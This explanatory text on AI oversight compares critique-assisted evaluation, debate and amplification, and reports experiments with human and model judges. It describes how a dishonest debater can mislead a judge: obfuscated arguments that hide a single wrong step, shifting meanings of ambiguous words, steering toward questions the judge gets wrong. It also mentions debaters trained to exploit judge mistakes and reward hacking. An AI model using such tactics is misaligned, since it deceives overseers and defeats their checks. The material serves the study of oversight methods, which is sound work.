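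None of these experiments measured how often a critic and people checking parts miss the same flaws. To find out, researchers could plant flaws in a set of outputs and test each method on them separately. If the critic missed 30% of the flaws and people missed 20%, both would miss about 6% if their errors were independent. A much higher figure would mean that the two methods tend to miss the same flaws.

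## How do the two methods relate to debate?

Debate lets the other side answer a critic's objection, which critique-assisted evaluation does not. Under the rules that Irving and colleagues proposed, two models each answer the same question, then take turns making a limited number of short statements. A human judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information. That model wins, the other loses, and developers train the models on the result. After training, users can ask a model for its answer without holding a debate.

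In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening after Alice's objection would have ruled out Bali for a bad reason.

Neither model has to defend an answer it believes to be false, and both may give the same answer. A debater can also win by refuting just one of its opponent's points. Irving and colleagues hope that this makes honesty the best strategy, because they think it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They acknowledge that only experiments can show whether this is true for a given kind of question.

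### A critique is a debate with no reply

A critique is a debate that stops after the first objection. Suppose a critic objects that the averaging function in the frost program crashes on an empty file. In a debate, the program's author could reply that the first function stops with a warning if the file is empty, so the averaging function never runs. The critic could answer that the first function only checks whether the file exists. The judge then only has to check one line instead of working out how the functions interact.

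Replies should help most with false alarms, which evaluators often find hard to reject alone. But a misleading reply could persuade the judge to dismiss a real flaw, and the critic would then need another turn. More turns help only if the argument eventually reaches something the judge can check.

### A debate follows one path through the tree

Suppose a question splits into four subquestions, each of those splits into four more, and so on for five levels. The bottom level has 4⁵ = 1,024 small questions. In decomposition-based oversight, someone answers all of them, and others combine the answers level by level. In a debate, Alice answers the main question and its four subquestions, and Bob picks the subanswer he thinks is wrong. Alice then supports that subanswer with four smaller answers, and Bob picks again. After five choices, they reach one small question, which the judge settles.

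This works because a wrong answer must come from a mistake. Either one of Alice's four subanswers is wrong, or they don't support her conclusion, which the judge can check directly. Bob can lead the judge to the mistake if he knows where it is, but if he chooses at random and only one of the small answers is wrong, he will find it once in 1,024 debates on average.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. She has to split her total between the two halves, and claims four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob disputes the second count. Alice then claims one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob again disputes the second count. She claims one prime in 13–14 and one in 15–16, and Bob disputes the one in 15–16. Alice now has to name that prime, and chooses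 15. The judge only has to do some addition and notice that 15 = 3 × 5. For a count up to a million, Bob would need 20 choices.

Small errors are also less likely to add up along a single path. In the tree with 1,024 small questions, the judge makes about six decisions: one at each of five levels, on whether the subanswers support the answer, and one on whether the last answer is right. If each decision has an independent 99% chance of being right, all six are right about 94% of the time. With 1,024 separate checks of the same accuracy, the chance that all are right is about 0.003%. However, a dishonest debater will try to steer the argument towards questions the judge gets wrong, and the judge's accuracy on those may be far below 99%.

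### How much could a judge settle?

Irving and colleagues compare debate with the way computer scientists classify problems. They replace the human judge with a fast program that always follows its rule correctly, and ask what kinds of question it can settle with different amounts of help. "Fast" means that the program runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

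| What the judge receives | Example of a question the judge can settle | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | Is this number prime? | P |
| An answer with one checkable argument | Can a route shorter than 500 miles visit all these towns? | NP |
| An answer and the best objection to it | Is there a travel plan that no objection defeats? | Σ₂P |
| Many alternating moves | Can the first player force a win in this turn-limited game of Go? | PSPACE |

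In the second row, a model can show the judge the route. The third row corresponds to a single critique, and has the same form as Saunders and colleagues' formula for an answer that survives every critique. Debate continues the alternation:

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …).

Here q is the question, each x is a move, and H is the judge's verdict. The formula is true if Alice can win whatever Bob replies. Computer scientists generally believe that each class in the table contains problems that the previous one does not, though nobody has proved it.

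The result assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power and always make the best move. Irving and colleagues call it only an analogy and do not expect real models to solve every problem in PSPACE. People may also reject a sound argument because it conflicts with what they already believe, or fail to follow one that uses unfamiliar concepts.

Some false answers also have no single wrong step. If the debaters are predicting the result of a random process, Alice can choose a series of events that are each plausible but together extremely unlikely. Bob cannot refute her by pointing to any one of them. Following one path is a poor way to find this kind of cross-part flaw.

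Irving and colleagues tested debate with an image program as the judge. The program tried to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels, which two debaters who saw the whole image took turns revealing. With six random pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time when its opponent had to commit to a digit in advance, and 74.4% when the opponent could change its answer. The debaters could not lie about the pixels, so the test provides little evidence about arguments in ordinary language.

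### Where the equivalence with amplification breaks down

Irving and colleagues describe debate and amplification as approximately equivalent. In theory, a long debate between two opponents can solve the same problems as amplification, which repeatedly divides questions into smaller ones, because both correspond to the complexity class PSPACE. In amplification, the model that answers questions resembles a debater, and the person who combines the answers resembles the judge.

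The main difference is who asks the subquestions. In amplification, a person or a model that imitates the person asks them. In debate, the opponent chooses what to challenge and wins by finding a weak point.

This matters when there are too many possible subquestions for a person to choose well. If the traveller has 1,000 possible destinations and can compare only two at a time, amplification needs about ten levels of comparisons to find the best. A debate needs two moves, because if Alice names anything but the best destination, Bob can name a better one.

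Developers could remove this advantage by training the model that writes subquestions to choose ones that expose inconsistencies in the answers. Another difference is that amplification gives feedback at every step and can rely on imitation, while debate gives feedback on the whole exchange and uses reinforcement learning. Irving and colleagues think developers could adjust these features in either direction.

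### Errors that neither side can find

Bob can expose a false answer only if he can find the mistake. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often keep an opponent from finding it. They had people debate physics problems, and had already found ways to counter several other dishonest tactics. One such tactic was to use an ambiguous word and later pick whichever meaning was convenient. With AI debaters, the solution was to save a copy of the model when it used the word, so that the opponent could later ask the copy what it had meant.

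They found no solution for what they call obfuscated arguments. In these, both debaters know the conclusion is false, and a few steps in the argument are wrong. But the argument is too long to search, and neither debater knows which steps are wrong.

Bob can know that a conclusion is false without being able to find the mistake. For example, a quick test can show that a very large number has factors without revealing them. If Alice claims that the number has no factors below some value and none above it, Bob knows that one of these claims is wrong, but he would have to know something about the factors to say which. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because Bob might convince the judge that the test is much easier than finding the factors, but the physics arguments were harder to recognise.

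An example from logic shows how to build such an argument. Suppose Alice is defending a false claim, F. She picks a statement, A, that either side would give a 50% chance of being true, then claims that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is wrong, because if A is true, it cannot imply F, and if A is false, the first claim is wrong. Alice then supports each claim with two smaller ones, chosen so that both are right if the claim is right and exactly one is wrong if it isn't. After ten rounds she has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 steps, of which one is wrong, and Bob has no idea which.

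If Bob picks a step for the judge to examine, it will be correct 1,023 times out of 1,024. A critic may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to point to a specific flaw, which is an extreme case of the discriminator-critique gap. People who check all 1,024 steps might find the mistake, but they would probably also flag some correct steps. The equivalent problem in amplification is splitting a question into subquestions that include some the model cannot answer.

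The judge can't reject all long arguments, because an honest one can look the same when the dishonest debater claims that it must contain an error but doesn't know where. Barnes and Christiano give two partly completed honest arguments about physics. In one, the largest disagreement over any final step was between nearly 100% and 96% confidence. Judges would often have had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

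They concluded that people can trust an argument only if a random search would find any flaw in it. Such an argument has to be fairly short, or robust enough that it fails only if many steps are wrong. They believed that many important decisions cannot be justified by either kind of argument.

### Estimating how likely each step is to be wrong

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each one is true. Alice then chooses a probability to challenge and says whether it is too high or too low. She splits that subclaim in turn, and they continue until they reach one the judge can check.

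Suppose the debate has reached four final subclaims, exactly one of which is wrong, and neither side knows which. Bob can give each a 75% chance of being true and add that exactly one of them is false. If Alice says that one of his probabilities is too low, her reward in the final round is

judge's verdict − Bob's probability,

where the verdict is 1 for true and 0 for false. She gains 0.25 if the subclaim is true and loses 0.75 if it is false, so on average she gets 0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0. But if all four are true and she knows it, she gains 0.25 every time. An honest argument therefore earns more than an obfuscated one.

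Alice can also earn a reward in earlier rounds if Bob's new probabilities don't fit his previous estimate and she correctly predicts the direction of the error. These rewards grow from round to round. If Bob gives dishonest estimates at first, he loses more when Alice eventually catches him than he gained before.

An honest Alice can count on winning only under two conditions. She must know the correct answers to all her subclaims, and her argument must be stable. An argument is stable to degree ρ if, whenever each subanswer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability

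ρ × ε

of being wrong. If two-thirds of studies support a drug, the claim that most of them do has ρ = 4, because each supporting study would need a 25% chance of being wrong before the majority could disappear for certain. If an argument has 1,000 steps and fails if any of them is wrong, ρ is 1,000. Bob could then reject the conclusion while giving every step a 99.9% chance of being true, and an honest Alice would gain only 0.001 by correcting him on one step.

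Many mathematical proofs are like this, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking mathematical steps by computer and using debate for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence. If an argument is unstable, Bob can still win on average, so when the method errs, it tends to reject sound arguments rather than accept unsound ones.

The amount of computation Bob needs also limits how finely Alice can split a claim, because it includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims at each step. That factor is 4,096 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten.

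The guarantee concerns what the models learn to do on average, not whether the judge reaches the right verdict in every debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved theorems and did not train any models. They leave open how to deal with systematic human errors and with information that debaters might hide in their subclaims. A July 2026 revision corrects a mistake in the main theorem caused by the earlier version's definition of stability.

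### What happened when people judged debates

Early trials with people were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a text wrote arguments for a right and a wrong answer to a question about it. These arguments did not help judges who had not read the whole text. Later that year, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments, but judges still did about as well without the arguments as with them.

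The next studies were more positive. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) summarise two of them in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges in this situation, and that more persuasive debaters helped them more. But Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debaters who can quote a hidden text may help mainly by finding evidence. Debate's advantage was smaller when judges could see the text themselves.

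Two newer trials compared debate with a single adviser on factual claims, one by Carro and colleagues and the other by Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 2025). In both, the adviser argued for an assigned answer that was wrong about half the time.

| Judges' accuracy | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
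| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Rahman and colleagues asked 68 people, half with mainstream views and half sceptical, to judge claims about COVID-19. GPT-4o played the debaters and the adviser, and judges could ask questions. After 448 sessions with debaters and 448 with the adviser, debate had a clear advantage of ten percentage points. The advantage was 15 points for judges with mainstream views and about five for sceptical judges, though the five-point difference could have been due to chance.

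Debate's advantage depends heavily on how often the adviser is wrong. The detailed results imply that judges were right about 84% of the time when the adviser argued for the truth and 37% when it argued for a falsehood. An adviser that was right in a share p of cases would therefore match debate when

0.84p + 0.37(1 − p) = 0.70,

which gives p ≈ 0.70. If people had trusted it to the same extent, an adviser that was right more often than that would have done better than debate. The trial shows that debate protects people from an unreliable adviser, not that it is better than an adviser who is usually right.

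Carro and colleagues used claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Claude Opus 4.5 served as both the debaters and the adviser. Their experiments involved 507 people in five conditions. Judges became significantly more accurate after reading a debate but not after consulting the adviser.

This is weaker evidence than it may appear that debate beats an adviser, because the two groups' starting accuracy differed by ten points. The percentages imply about 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the adviser group. With groups of this size, chance alone would produce a difference of nine points or more in final accuracy about a quarter of the time. Judges in two other groups read debates before discussing them, and accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other. Neither increase was statistically significant after the researchers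 corrected for multiple tests. Discussion added little, but votes weighted by confidence among people who had read debates raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

### Is a reply worth having?

None of these trials tested whether people judge better with a full debate than with a single critique. Elasky and colleagues made this comparison, but with models as the judges. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. The single adviser defended its own solution, so it never had to argue against its own answer.

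Debate beat the adviser with three of the five pairs of models, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. But the whole improvement came from the critic's opening statement. In 94–99% of cases, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate.

In the other two pairs, the critic was about as good as the judge at recognising wrong solutions, so it added little. Those judges also did less of their own checking when they had a critic. For example, gpt-oss-20B checked the solution itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. Like the people who deferred to an assistant's report, it seems to have repeated the critic's opinion without testing it.

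Replies may still be useful in training, even if they rarely change a verdict. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that judges were equally accurate with one-turn and two-turn debates. But in the one-turn version, judges were more accurate when models had been trained to compete than when they had been trained as separate advisers, even though the arguments were presented in the same format. Competition apparently improved the models' initial arguments.

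More recent training results are mixed. According to Carro and colleagues, one 2026 study found that debate training reduced reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing what its developers want. In another, training with a weaker model as the judge improved mathematical accuracy, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.
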